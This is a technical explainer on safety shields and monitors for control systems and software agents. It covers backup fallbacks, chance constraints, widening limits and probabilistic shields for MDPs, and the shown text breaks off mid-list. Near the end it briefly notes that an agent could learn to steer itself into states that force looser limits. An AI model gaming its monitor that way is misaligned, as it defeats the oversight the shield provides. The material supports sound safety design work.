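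The fallback has two parts. A recovery policy tries to bring the system to rest, and a second controller keeps it there. For a running robot, the first would slow it to a standstill and the second would keep it upright. The recovery policy can be a neural network, because the shield tests it in simulation each time before relying on it. A poor recovery policy makes the shield intervene more often, but does not make the system unsafe as long as the simulation is accurate.

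Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that must move to the right while balancing a pole. The agent had trained on 200-step runs. In 1,000-step runs, almost none of the states it visited were safe without the shield, while all were safe with it. A version without a recovery policy was equally safe but barely moved, because it could never leave the states where the balancing controller was already sufficient. The theory assumes exact, deterministic, polynomial dynamics, which the cart only approximates, so Bastani acknowledges that the formal guarantee does not strictly cover this experiment.

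Two later methods relax the assumption of exact, deterministic dynamics. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) stores the fallback controller and, after rejecting an action, keeps using that controller if it still passes the check, so the shield need not construct a new one each time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics model from data and requires only that the fallback succeed with high probability.

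A single fallback can also make a shield needlessly restrictive. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares model predictive shielding with gatekeeper, a filter that varies when the fallback takes over. Model predictive shielding checks whether the agent can act for one more period and then hand over safely. Gatekeeper checks many handover times, up to a chosen limit, and accepts the agent's action if any of them is safe. Because one period is among those times, gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more.

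In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to retreat into a side pocket. Under model predictive shielding, the robot kept retreating and never reached its goal, although the agent kept control on 55.3% of steps. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket for the first pass and then reached the goal, and the agent kept control on 87.5% of steps. These figures are averages over only five starting positions. Gatekeeper's wider search took about 11 milliseconds per check instead of 1.3, but running the simulations in parallel removed the difference.

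Gatekeeper has a drawback when the agent is hard to predict. If the handover will be safe only in six seconds, the agent's actions until then are part of the fallback plan. The shield needs a record of those actions in advance and must be able to carry them out itself if the agent does something else. This is easy when the agent is a simple controller that steers towards a waypoint. A language model may propose a different plan at the next step, so its shield would have to record the whole sequence of proposed actions or check only one action at a time.

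### A fallback that works without the camera

The examples so far assume that the current state is known. Many robots estimate it from camera images with a neural network, which can be badly wrong in conditions unlike those in its training data. A fallback that relies on the same estimate may fail along with the agent. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore requires a fallback plan that uses only measurements that remain reliable, such as readings from a drone's own speed and orientation sensors.

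The plan has to end in a recovery region, a set of states where the robot can safely stay without the camera. For example, a drone that has landed in a field with its motors off no longer needs to detect obstacles. Landing is not safe everywhere, so the drone has to stay within reach of a suitable place while its camera is still working.

At each step, the controller computes a normal plan, which uses the camera, and a fallback plan, which does not. The fallback must reach the recovery region despite any disturbance in W and any camera error up to a chosen bound. Both plans must start with the same action, so if the camera fails before the next step, the robot has already carried out the first step of the fallback and can continue with the second. Without this requirement, the normal plan's first action could take the robot somewhere from which the fallback might not reach the recovery region.

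In a simulated flight, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land, such as a busy road. The controller kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a plan to land on the far side. A comparison controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera failed came down on the strip. Both controllers had a perfect monitor in this test, so the difference came entirely from planning ahead.

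A real monitor has to infer from indirect signs that the camera estimate has become unreliable. Sinha and colleagues use an anomaly score, which is higher for unusual images, and choose the alarm threshold by a method called conformal prediction. They first record runs in which the true state is known. For each run in which the camera error exceeds the bound, they note the anomaly score at the first such moment. Let m be the number of these scores. During operation, the monitor compares the current score with them and, leaving ties aside, raises an alarm if

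(number of recorded scores above the current one + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ 1 − δ,

where δ is a risk setting. With m = 39 and δ = 0.075, the monitor stays silent only if at least 37 of the 39 recorded scores are higher than the current one. If a new fault comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking, so the chance of a missed alarm is 3 in 40, or 7.5%. The general bound that Sinha and colleagues prove is slightly looser, δ + 1/(m + 1), which is 10% here. A total risk of 5% takes at least 19 recorded faults, since with fewer the monitor would have to raise an alarm all the time.

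The main experiment used a flight simulator in which an aircraft had to taxi along a runway without straying more than 6 m from the centre line. The aircraft's neural network had trained on 40,000 labelled images from clear mornings, but the test runs also included other times of day and weather such as rain and snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues set the monitor's threshold with 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The rate of missed faults stayed below the bound at every risk setting. False alarms, meaning stops in runs without a camera fault, were close to zero even at a total risk of 5%. At 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed.

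The remaining stops, up to a fifth, were unnecessary in hindsight, mostly because a large camera error doesn't always lead an aircraft off the runway. Stopped aircraft also stayed stopped because the method has no rule for returning to normal operation. The more important limit is that the monitor was calibrated on the same mix of weather as the test. If conditions change, the bound grows by a term that measures the change, and nobody can calculate that term for weather that hasn't been recorded. The 100 runs still take far less work than retraining the network, so an operator could repeat the calibration for each new airport or season.

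### Plans that are safe only for a limited time

Some shields leave out the final safe set and check only that the fallback avoids harm for the next few seconds. In the braking example, suppose the shield simulates only two seconds: 0.1 s of normal driving, 0.5 s of delay and 1.4 s of braking. The car covers about 35 m in that time and is still moving at 13 m/s. If the obstacle is 40 m ahead, the simulation shows no collision, so the shield lets the car continue, although it needs 50 m to stop even if it brakes immediately. Later checks will predict the collision, but by then braking cannot prevent it.

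Designers accept this risk when they cannot define a final safe set in advance. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for robots that discover obstacles as they move. The paper distinguishes a backup policy, which is certain to reach a set where the system can stay safe, from a general fallback policy, which may be safe for only a few seconds. The shield simulates a library of fallback policies, such as stopping, reversing or turning in various directions. It records the smallest safety margin, H, along each simulated path and discards policies whose H is not positive.

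The shield then works out which actions are acceptable for each remaining policy. An action is acceptable if H does not fall too quickly as it approaches zero, a condition known as a control barrier function (CBF) constraint:

dH/dt ≥ −α(H),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The shield selects the policy with the widest range of acceptable actions and applies the action in that range closest to the agent's proposal.

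Kim and colleagues tested the method in several simulations, including three demanding ones. The table gives the share of 100 runs that ended in a collision or left the shield without an acceptable action.

| Simulation | Policy Library CBF | Shields with a single fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital corridor with stretchers that fill its width | 12% | 86–100% |
| Car on a road with a patch of black ice | 0% | 14–82% |
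| Drone among moving obstacles in a warehouse | 0% | 68–77% |

In the hospital, the stretchers moved faster than the robot, so stopping or retreating along the corridor could not work for long, and the robot had to wait in a side room. It reached its goal in 86% of runs, while no other method exceeded 14%. On the ice, friction fell to a quarter of its normal value, which makes braking distances about four times as long, and changing lanes was often the only safe option. In the warehouse, expanding the library from four flight directions to 64 cut the failure rate from 8% to 0%, while the average computation time rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds.

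A large library alone was not enough. In the hospital, one version used the same library but always chose the smallest change to the agent's action, and it succeeded in only 1% of runs. It tended to let the robot continue along its route until there was too little time or space to escape. Choosing the policy with the most acceptable actions left the robot more ways out. The comparison with single fallbacks is less fair, because engineers had verified those only for the starting conditions, which the tests changed. The results show that alternatives help when a fallback stops working, but they don't show that a final safe set is unnecessary.

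Kim and colleagues also prove that if some safe path keeps at least half a metre from every obstacle, any library path that always stays less than half a metre from that safe path is safe too. This covers only the simulated period. A library with a safe path now may have none at the next check, when the simulation extends slightly further ahead or the robot sees a new obstacle. In that case, the shield applies the policy with the largest H, without any guarantee of safety.

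Recursive feasibility requires stronger conditions. Every policy in the library must be a backup policy that ends in a set where the system can stay, H must satisfy the CBF condition for each policy, and the dynamics and safety limits must not change. Under these conditions, if H is positive for some policy at the start, the constraint on the selected policy keeps H positive for that policy until the next check, so every check has at least one acceptable policy.

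The hospital does not meet these conditions, because a stretcher coming into view changes the safety limits. A designer could restore the guarantee by including unseen stretchers among the possible disturbances. The robot would then have to plan as if a stretcher were approaching behind every corner at 3 m/s, and enter a stretch of corridor only if it could reach a room before the stretcher arrived and safely remain there. It would progress more slowly, and might have to refuse the trip if the corridor had too few rooms.

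## What to do when random disturbances can remove every safe action

The admission rule in the previous section works only if every disturbance stays within a known bound. But customer payments, surges in web traffic and gusts of wind have no known upper limit. A shield exposed to such disturbances also needs a rule for states where no permitted action meets the safety limits.

### How one large disturbance removes every permitted action

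Suppose an agent manages a company's balance in a foreign currency, which must stay between −10 and 10 million dollars. Once a minute the agent can buy or sell up to 1 million, and customers' payments then change the balance by a random amount. In millions of dollars,

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + wₖ, with −1 ≤ uₖ ≤ 1.

Assume that w follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A normal distribution gives some probability to payments of any size, so no trade can make it certain that the next balance will be within the limits. The designer has to settle for a chance constraint, a limit that the system may break with at most a stated probability ε:

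Pr(−10 ≤ xₖ₊₁ ≤ 10 | xₖ) ≥ 1 − ε.

For ε = 2.3%, the margin is two standard deviations, or 0.5 million. The monitor therefore permits a trade only if it puts the balance between −9.5 million and 9.5 million before the next payments arrive.

The balance can exceed the limit while the agent still has a permitted action. At 10.3 million, for example, the agent can sell 0.8 million and return to 9.5 million. Above 10.5 million, no trade meets the chance constraint. At 10.8 million, selling the full 1 million leaves 9.8 million, with a 21% chance that the balance will be above 10 million a minute later. This is less serious than the shopping cart's situation after its third removal, because a few more sales will probably bring the balance back, but until then the shield cannot provide its guarantee.

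Now suppose the agent always holds as much currency as the monitor permits, so it returns to 9.5 million every minute. The balance breaks the limit in 2.3% of minutes, as the designer allowed. (This is a limit for each minute separately, and capping the risk over a whole task takes a separate budget.) The agent runs out of permitted trades only if more than 1 million arrives in one minute. That is four standard deviations, and its probability is 0.000032. Over 20,000 independent minutes, or about two weeks, the chance that it happens at least once is

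1 − (1 − 0.000032)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47.

Over 100,000 minutes it is about 96%.

A wider margin delays this event but cannot rule it out. Permitted trades exist only while the balance is between −10.5 and 10.5 million, and a payment of more than 20 million would push it out of that range whatever the agent had done. Each minute therefore carries at least some fixed probability p > 0 of leaving the range, so the chance of staying inside it for n minutes is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Fiacchini and colleagues note that unbounded disturbances almost surely drive the state out of any bounded set, meaning with probability 1 over unlimited time. The wait can be very long. If the agent aimed for 8 million instead of 9.5 million, the probability per minute would fall below one in 10²⁰. The greater danger would then be that real payments are not normally distributed, for instance because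 they are heavy-tailed.

### Assuming a bound

The simplest repair is to assume that no disturbance is larger than some bound b. The monitor then permits a trade only if

|xₖ + uₖ| ≤ 10 − b.

With b = 1, each trade must leave the balance between −9 and 9. The agent can always make such a trade from within the limits, since even at a balance of 10, selling 1 million leaves 9. As long as the bound holds, the agent never breaks the limit or runs out of permitted trades.

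However, a payment above 1 million, which is the event that previously removed every permitted trade, is still as likely as before. The 47% is now the probability that the assumption fails. Raising the bound does not help here, because if payments of 1.1 million could arrive every minute, they would outpace sales of 1 million, and no balance would be safe against every disturbance the designer allows for.

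Most research on recursive feasibility under random disturbances assumes that the disturbances are bounded, according to the literature review in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Knaup and Tsiotras, 2024). Some of these papers get the bound by cutting off the tails of a normal distribution. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) adopts a bound because recursive feasibility is "generally unattainable" without one, but notes that a bound alone is not enough. A plan that meets a chance constraint covers most of the disturbances within the bound, and a disturbance it doesn't cover can still lead to a state with no feasible plan. The controller therefore needs extra constraints that cover every disturbance within the bound.

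*Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Jacumet and colleagues, 2022) puts those extra constraints into a separate backup planner. An optimistic planner treats the safety limits as chance constraints, while the backup planner satisfies them for every disturbance within the bound. Let X₀ be the set of states from which the backup planner can do this. The controller applies the optimistic action only if every disturbance within the bound would lead to a state in X₀, which is the admission rule from the previous section. If the action fails this test, or if the optimistic planner finds no plan, the backup planner chooses the action. Since safety depends only on the test, the optimistic planner can use any risk level and needs no final safe set. An earlier version, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues,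 2020), plans the backup trajectory with reachable sets, which contain every state a system could get to in a given time.

In the currency example with b = 1, the set X₀ runs from −10 million to 10 million. A payment that takes the balance to 11 million breaks the assumption, and neither planner has a guarantee. For such cases, *Safety and Efficiency in Model Predictive Control for Systems with Uncertainty* (Brüdigam, 2022) proposes choosing the action that minimises the probability of breaking the limits. At 11 million, that means selling the full 1 million, which leaves a 50% chance that the balance will be above 10 million a minute later. The rule always produces an action, but the probability of breaking the limits can still be high.

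### Planning from the predicted state

A designer who does not assume a bound on the size of disturbances has to give up something else. Knaup and Tsiotras find that earlier fixes for unbounded disturbances either change the state from which the controller plans or loosen the safety limits.

Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, change the starting state. Their controller keeps a planned state z alongside the real state x and tracks the gap between them, e = x − z. In the currency example, the planner chooses a trade v, and a fixed correction then closes half of the gap each minute:

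zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + vₖ
uₖ = vₖ − 0.5eₖ
eₖ₊₁ = 0.5eₖ + wₖ.

The gap does not depend on the plan, so the designer can calculate in advance how large it is likely to be at each step. A set that contains the gap with at least a stated probability is called a probabilistic reachable set. Here the standard deviation of the gap settles at about 0.29 million. A margin of 0.6 million keeps the risk of breaking the limit below 2.3%, so the planned balance has to stay between −9.4 million and 9.4 million.

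Each new plan starts from the balance that the previous plan predicted for this minute, whatever the real balance is. Payments cannot change that prediction, so the rest of the old plan still meets the tightened limits. If the old plan ends in a suitable final set, the controller can extend it by one step. Under that condition, a controller that has a plan at the start has one at every later step. The method is called indirect feedback because the measured balance affects the trade through the correction and the objective that the planner minimises.

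What the method promises is

Pr(xₖ is within the limits | x₀) ≥ 1 − ε for every k.

The probability is calculated at the start, from x₀ alone. Suppose the plan predicted a balance of 9.4 million, but payments have taken it to 11 million. The gap is 1.6 million, so the correction sells 0.8 million. If the planner sells nothing more, the expected balance a minute later is 10.2 million, and the chance of being over the limit is 79%. Selling the full 1 million would reduce that chance to 50%. The planner may sell more to reduce its cost, but the safety limits don't require it to, because the planned balance of 9.4 million meets them. The promise still holds because, under the normal model, a gap this large is too rare to affect the average over all runs.

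A gap of more than 2 million would also make the correction alone sell more than the permitted 1 million. Hewing and colleagues note that a controller can generally keep hard limits on its actions only if disturbances are bounded. *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees* (2023) notes that methods for unbounded disturbances typically turn these limits into chance constraints as well. If the real system physically cannot exceed the limit, the gap no longer follows its equation, so the proof does not apply.

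Hewing and colleagues compared four controllers on a simulated system whose speed was allowed to exceed a limit in at most 20% of runs at any step. They ran each controller 1,000 times, first with a correct model and then with an actuator only a fifth as strong as the model assumed.

| Controller | Highest breach rate at any step, correct model | The same, weak actuator | Average cost, weak actuator |
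|---|---|---|---|
| Plan ignores the measured state | 10.3% | 21.7% | 130 |
| Indirect feedback | 8.0% | 19.8% | 91 |
| Plan starts from the measured state if feasible, otherwise from the predicted one | 6.9% | 11.0% | 146 |
| Indirect feedback with a penalty for expected breaches | not reported | 11.3% | 117 |

With a correct model, indirect feedback cost almost the same as planning from the measured state (7.76 against 7.71) and kept the breach rate well within the 20% limit. With the weak actuator, its breach rate came close to the limit and was nearly twice that of the controller that used the measured state. Adding a penalty for expected breaches removed most of that difference without affecting the guarantee for a correct model.

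The approach has since spread beyond linear systems. *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (2024) uses probabilistic reachable sets to guarantee chance constraints for nonlinear systems with unbounded disturbances, and requires only a known bound on the variance of the disturbances.

### The flat-tyre dispute

Fiacchini and colleagues object to planning from a predicted state instead of the system's actual state. A low probability of a puncture, calculated before the journey, doesn't help a driver whose tyre is already flat. They also find the methods inconsistent, because a controller cannot start from an infeasible state but can continue from the same state one step later by planning from a fictitious one.

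Hewing and colleagues had already given the main reply seven years earlier. They define the chance constraint by what is known at the start, and they show that the forecast from a particular later state can violate the constraint even though the runs as a whole satisfy it. Requiring every such forecast to meet the constraint can make a controller too cautious and often leave it without a plan. Their guarantee applies to the average over all runs, so it still holds after an unlucky run.

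Both sides are right, but they are describing different probabilities. The probability given x₀ is an average of the probabilities given each state the run might have reached by then. If one run in 100 has a 79% chance of breaking the limit and the others have a 1.5% chance, the average is still 2.3%. A company that runs thousands of identical agents can use this average to estimate how many breaches to expect, but someone responsible for the one agent whose balance is 11 million needs the probability given that balance.

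The analogy is a little unfair because indirect feedback corrects for the real state at once, and only its check of the limits does not account for the puncture. The weak-actuator test shows that this omission can still matter when the model is wrong. The methods treat the first step differently because a controller has no earlier prediction to use at the start. That explains the inconsistency but does not make the later state any safer.

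Several methods lie between the two positions. Köhler and Zeilinger, in *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint* (2022), let the optimiser start the plan anywhere between the measured state x and the predicted state z:

starting state = a·x + (1 − a)·z, with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

Schlüter and Allgöwer extend this idea in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023). They note that using the measurement even partially stops the constraints from becoming mostly independent of the current state. In *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026), the guarantee restarts whenever the measured state is feasible, so it depends on the most recent such state instead of x₀. After a puncture, for example, the guarantee would date from when the tyre was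 last sound.

Knaup and Tsiotras also criticise methods that discard the latest measurement, but their own proof of recursive feasibility starts each plan from the predicted mean and spread of the state and brings in the measurement through a feedback rule. When disturbances are unbounded, starting from the prediction is hard to avoid without changing the limits.

### Widening the limits by the smallest factor

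Fiacchini and colleagues' controller always plans from the measured state. If no plan meets the chance constraints, it multiplies the limits by a factor γ just large enough for a plan to exist.

In the currency example with a balance of 11 million, the best available trade leaves 10 million. Adding the margin of 0.5 million gives 10.5 million, so the smallest factor is γ = 1.05. The controller can then guarantee with 97.7% probability that the next balance will be below 10.5 million, although the chance of breaking the original limit is still 50%. The scheme therefore replaces a guarantee that no available trade can meet with a weaker one that can be met from the current state.

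The full scheme handles several state variables and plans N steps ahead. Fiacchini and colleagues fit an ellipse (or its equivalent in more dimensions) inside the state limits and measure the size of a state, ‖z‖, on the same scale, so that the ellipse has radius r. The state planned for i steps ahead must satisfy

‖zᵢ‖ ≤ γₓr − ρ(1 − λⁱ), with γₓ ≥ 1.

The term ρ(1 − λⁱ) is the margin for disturbances, the radius of a probabilistic reachable set. The prediction error i steps ahead stays within this radius with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback shrinks an error, and ρ depends on the permitted risk. For n state variables and any distribution with a known variance,

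ρ = √(n/ε).

This gives 4.47 for two variables and ε = 10%. If the disturbances are known to be normal, 2.15 is enough, so not knowing the distribution more than doubles the margin. In the simulations described below, where r = 12.1 and λ = 0.75, the margin takes up about 4% of the radius one step ahead and 17% ten steps ahead.

Planned actions have a similar constraint with their own factor γᵤ. The controller minimises

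usual cost + η × max(γₓ − 1, γᵤ − 1),

where the penalty weight η is large (100,000 in the simulations), so that the controller widens the limits only when it has to. Since a large enough factor can accommodate any state, the problem always has a solution.

A designer can also keep the original limits and recalculate the risk. Fiacchini and colleagues solve the constraint for ρ with γₓ = 1 and convert the result into a probability. If the planned state is outside the limits, this calculation gives no guaranteed probability.

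The first action needs a separate rule because the controller carries it out immediately, so it isn't random and a chance constraint on it would be meaningless. Fiacchini and colleagues tried three rules on a simulated object whose position and speed both had to stay within ±40, with actions limited to ±10. The object started at position −40 with speed 40, where a standard controller that plans from either the measured or the predicted state cannot begin. The table gives averages and shares over 1,000 runs of ten steps. A state counts as within limits if it is inside the ellipse.

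| Limit on the first action | Mean cost | State within limits | Limit on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,999 | All runs from step 1 | Clearly broken at the start |
| Widened by γᵤ | 11,552 | No runs at step 2, 97% at step 3 | Broken in the first three steps, by less |
| Kept at ±10 | 15,460 | No runs at step 4, 97% at step 5 | Kept |

The controller recovered fastest when it could exceed the limit on its actions, which is impossible if the limit is physical. When it had to respect the limit, its forecasts were too optimistic. At the start, it forecast a 99% chance of being within the state limits at step 3 and a nearly 100% chance at step 4, but none of the 1,000 runs was within them at either step. Fiacchini and colleagues describe their forecasts as reasonably accurate overall and explain that this kind of mismatch arises because the plan allows later actions to exceed ±10, while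 each action must obey that limit when it is applied.

The new scheme and the standard controller had almost equal mean costs (2,951 and 2,956) when the system started at rest from position −30, far from the edge of the feasible region. From position −40 with speed 37, near the edge, the new scheme's mean cost was 8,584, 23% lower than the standard controller's 11,085.

That saving is hard to interpret because the new scheme had no limit on its first action, while the standard controller evidently did. Without that limit, a first action of −40 would have taken the standard controller from the earlier start of (−40, 40) to about (−20, 0), and it would not have been stuck. In the three-way test, keeping the hard limit raised the new scheme's cost by 55%, so the limit may account for much of the saving. The simulations show that the new scheme can act from states where the older one cannot start,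 but not that it performs better under the same limit on actions.

### Why the widening never quite vanishes

Fiacchini and colleagues also claim that the need for widening vanishes in expectation, which would mean that the average factor converges to 1. Whether it does depends on what the average is taken over.

The theorem conditions the average on the disturbances that have occurred. But once the starting state and all the disturbances are known, the current state is known too, so γ is a single number and there is nothing left to average. The proofs instead hold the current state xₖ fixed and average over the next disturbance wₖ.

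With this second meaning, the claim cannot be exactly true. The factor is never below 1, so its average can equal 1 only if the factor is certain to be 1. Normally distributed disturbances always leave some chance of a shock that makes widening necessary. If the currency balance is 9.5 million after a trade, the average factor for the next minute is about 1.00000018. This also contradicts the argument's intermediate claim that the factor is not expected to increase from one step to the next, because whenever the factor is 1, its expected value at the next step is slightly higher.

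The proof has a gap. It bounds the mean squared size of each planned state separately, but the factor depends on whichever planned state exceeds its limit the most, and the average of a maximum can be larger than each of the separate averages. Even the paper's bound on long-run cost, which relies on the same step, would allow an average factor of up to about 1.007 in the simulated example.

The weaker claim that widening will be rare and brief if large shocks are rare is still useful. It is plausible because feedback tends to bring the state back after a shock. But an average close to 1 does not limit how much widening a particular shock will require, and heavy-tailed disturbances would make large amounts of widening more common.

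### Letting the allowed violation change over time

Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, leave the safety limit L unchanged and adjust the allowed probability of breaking it. They replace the limit on risk at each step with a limit on a discounted total:

Σ dᵏ Pr(|xₖ| ≥ L) ≤ A, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor d is between 0 and 1, so later breaches count for less. The total A is the allowance.

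After each disturbance, the controller takes the rest of its old plan, corrects it for the disturbance, and calculates an upper bound on the discounted total from that point on. This bound becomes the new allowance. The corrected plan meets it by construction, so the controller always has a plan. A large shock makes the new allowance larger, but Yan and colleagues prove that on average

d × E[Aₖ₊₁] ≤ Aₖ − E[(xₖ/L)²].

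Here the current state is known, so the last average is (xₖ/L)². With d = 0.9, the allowance can grow by at most 11% per step on average, although a single shock can raise it by any amount. Adding up these inequalities shows that the original total, seen from the start, stays within the original allowance. This guarantee, like that of indirect feedback, holds on average over all runs.

Discounting makes the guarantee weak in the long run. Yan and colleagues' example uses d = 0.9 and A = 3.5. The weights of all steps add up to 10, and those from step 10 onwards add up to 3.49. A controller could therefore stay within the limit for ten steps, breach it at every step after that, and still satisfy the constraint. Yan and colleagues separately bound the long-run average cost, which restricts how far the state strays, but the chance constraint places almost no restriction on late breaches.

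In their simulation, the discounted total was about 0.83 out of the permitted 3.5. They attribute the unused part to Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of a breach using only the mean and variance:

Pr(|x| ≥ L) ≤ E[x²]/L².

For a currency balance that averages 9.5 million, this bound is 90%, although the true risk under the normal model is 2.3%. But the method works for any distribution with a known variance. *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (Yan, Goulart and Cannon, 2020) presents a later, less conservative version that selects the strength of the feedback while the system is running. The researchers explain that they use discounting because, with unbounded disturbances, a controller cannot in general guarantee both that it will always have a plan and that it will meet its constraint at every step.

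### What the repairs would mean for an agent's monitor

These methods come from control engineering and were tested on simulated systems with known equations. Any claim about how they would carry over to a monitor for a software agent is an inference.

Assuming a bound on disturbances makes most sense where something can enforce it. If the company's bank holds any payment above 1 million until a person approves it, the system actually satisfies the bound. An enforced cap on requests per minute or file size works the same way. Where nothing enforces the bound, the monitor should at least record every disturbance that exceeds it, because its guarantee no longer applies from that moment.

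A backup planner suits agents with a reliable fallback, such as a read-only mode. The agent's plans can be as ambitious as its owner likes, because the monitor only has to check that the fallback will still work after each action. That check also depends on a bound on the disturbances, so the monitor needs a rule for when a disturbance exceeds it. A reasonable rule would be to choose the least risky action and alert a person.

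Using the predicted state to approve individual actions looks dangerous. If an agent plans to upload confidential files to a private folder and a colleague makes the folder public in the meantime, a monitor that checks the upload against the folder's expected state would approve it. Probabilities calculated at the start are better suited to forecasting how often a large group of agents will break a limit.

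Widening works only for limits that can be exceeded by degrees. After the third removal in the shopping-cart example, the lowest total the agent could still reach was $50.99 against a budget of $50, so the budget would have to be widened by a factor of at least about 1.02. A monitor could stop the agent there and ask the user to accept the extra 99 cents, which is much better than letting the total reach $118.98. A rule against publishing private data or deleting the only copy of a file has no such factor. A person should approve any widening, because an agent that benefits from looser limits could learn to get itself into states that require them.

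A discounted total is a poor fit for an agent that runs for months. With a discount factor d of 0.9, harm at step 100 is weighted at about 0.00003, so an agent could cause harm late and still satisfy the constraint. The method would be easier to defend for a short task with a fixed end, if d is close to 1 and the agent cannot restart the count by opening a new session.

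## Sharing out an allowed probability of harm over a whole task

A chance constraint on each step does little to limit the risk of a long task. If every action has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 100 actions has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of causing harm at least once. The agent's owner would probably rather set one limit for the whole task, such as a 10% chance of harm. The shield then has to share out that allowance, although it decides on one action at a time and observes only the events that have actually happened.

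Research on this problem models the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each next state.

### Why it fails to judge each action alone

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a task with three steps. In each of the first two, the agent can act carefully, at no risk, or quickly, with a 10% chance of immediate harm. The third step has a 10% chance of harm whatever the agent does. Over the whole task, the probability of harm is 10% with no quick actions, 19% with one and 27.1% with two. If the limit is 20%, the agent can act quickly only once, in either of the first two steps.

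A δ-shield, which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, introduced, compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q(s, a) the lowest it can achieve after taking action a there. The shield permits the action if

δ × Q(s, a) ≤ V(s), with δ between 0 and 1.

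With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk. In each of the first two steps, that risk is 10% and a quick action raises it to 19%, so the shield permits both quick actions. The total risk then reaches 27.1%, which exceeds the 20% limit and is nearly three times the stricter 10% limit that Heck and colleagues also mention. Raising δ above 0.53 makes the shield block both quick actions, although allowing one would keep the total within the 20% limit. No value of δ works, because the right decision at the second step depends on what the agent did at the first, which the δ-shield does not record.

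*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield with the same gap. It permits an action if some continuation keeps the risk over the next few steps below a threshold, but it does not count the risk the agent has already taken. The agent can therefore reach a state where no action qualifies. The shield then permits only actions nearly as safe as the safest one available, but it can no longer keep the risk below the threshold.

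### Why no shield can be both safe and minimally intrusive

A shield that remembers the whole history avoids this mistake, but Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave alone every agent that would have stayed within it anyway.

The counterexample has only five states. A coin toss sends the agent to state A or state B, and in each, one action is harmless and the other is certain to cause harm. The allowed probability of harm is 50%, so an agent is safe if it would choose the harmful action in only one of these states, but not if it would choose it in both. Suppose the coin sends the agent to A, where it proposes the harmful action.

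- If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that would have acted harmlessly in B and was therefore within the limit.
- If the shield permits the action, it has to block the harmful action in B, or an agent that chooses harm in both states will cause it with certainty. But then the shield interferes with an agent that would choose harm only in B.

More memory or computing power would not help, because the shield needs information about what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and that cannot be determined from the history.

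The conflict disappears when the limit is zero, because the harmful action in A is then unacceptable whatever the agent would do in B. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) uses such absolute limits. Its shield blocks an action only if permitting it would make safety impossible to guarantee, and it always leaves at least one permitted action.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

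A shield for a probabilistic limit has to make some assumption about the branches it does not see. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would take the safest actions there. It adds up the extra risk along the observed history and permits an action as long as

Σ pₖ [Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ)] ≤ L − V(s₀),

where L is the limit and pₖ is the probability of reaching step k along this history. In the three-step task, the right-hand side is 20% − 10% = 10%. A quick first action uses up 9 percentage points. A quick second action would use another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which makes 17.1, so the shield blocks it.

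The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe agent, but it doesn't always keep the probability of harm within the limit. In the coin-toss task, the limit is 50%. The agent reaches state A half the time and state B the other half, so taking the harmful action in only one of them gives a 50% probability of harm. The shield therefore permits the harmful action in each state, and an agent that takes it in both always causes harm.

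The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in every unseen branch, so it permits a risky action only after the agent has been safer than this worst case. In the three-step task, the worst case is a 27.1% probability of harm, which is 7.1 points over the limit. A careful first action lowers it by 8.1 points, so the shield then permits a quick second action. A quick first action doesn't lower it at all, so the shield blocks it. This shield always keeps the probability of harm within the limit, but in the coin-toss task it blocks the harmful action in both states and leaves the whole allowance unused.

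A saturated shield also stays within the limit, but allowing any additional policy would exceed it. In the coin-toss task, one saturated shield permits the harmful action only in A and another permits it only in B. A third lets the agent take the harmful action with a probability of up to 30% in A and 70% in B. None of these shields is best for every agent, so the designer has to decide in advance how to divide the allowed probability of harm between A and B.

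Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they approach one gradually:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
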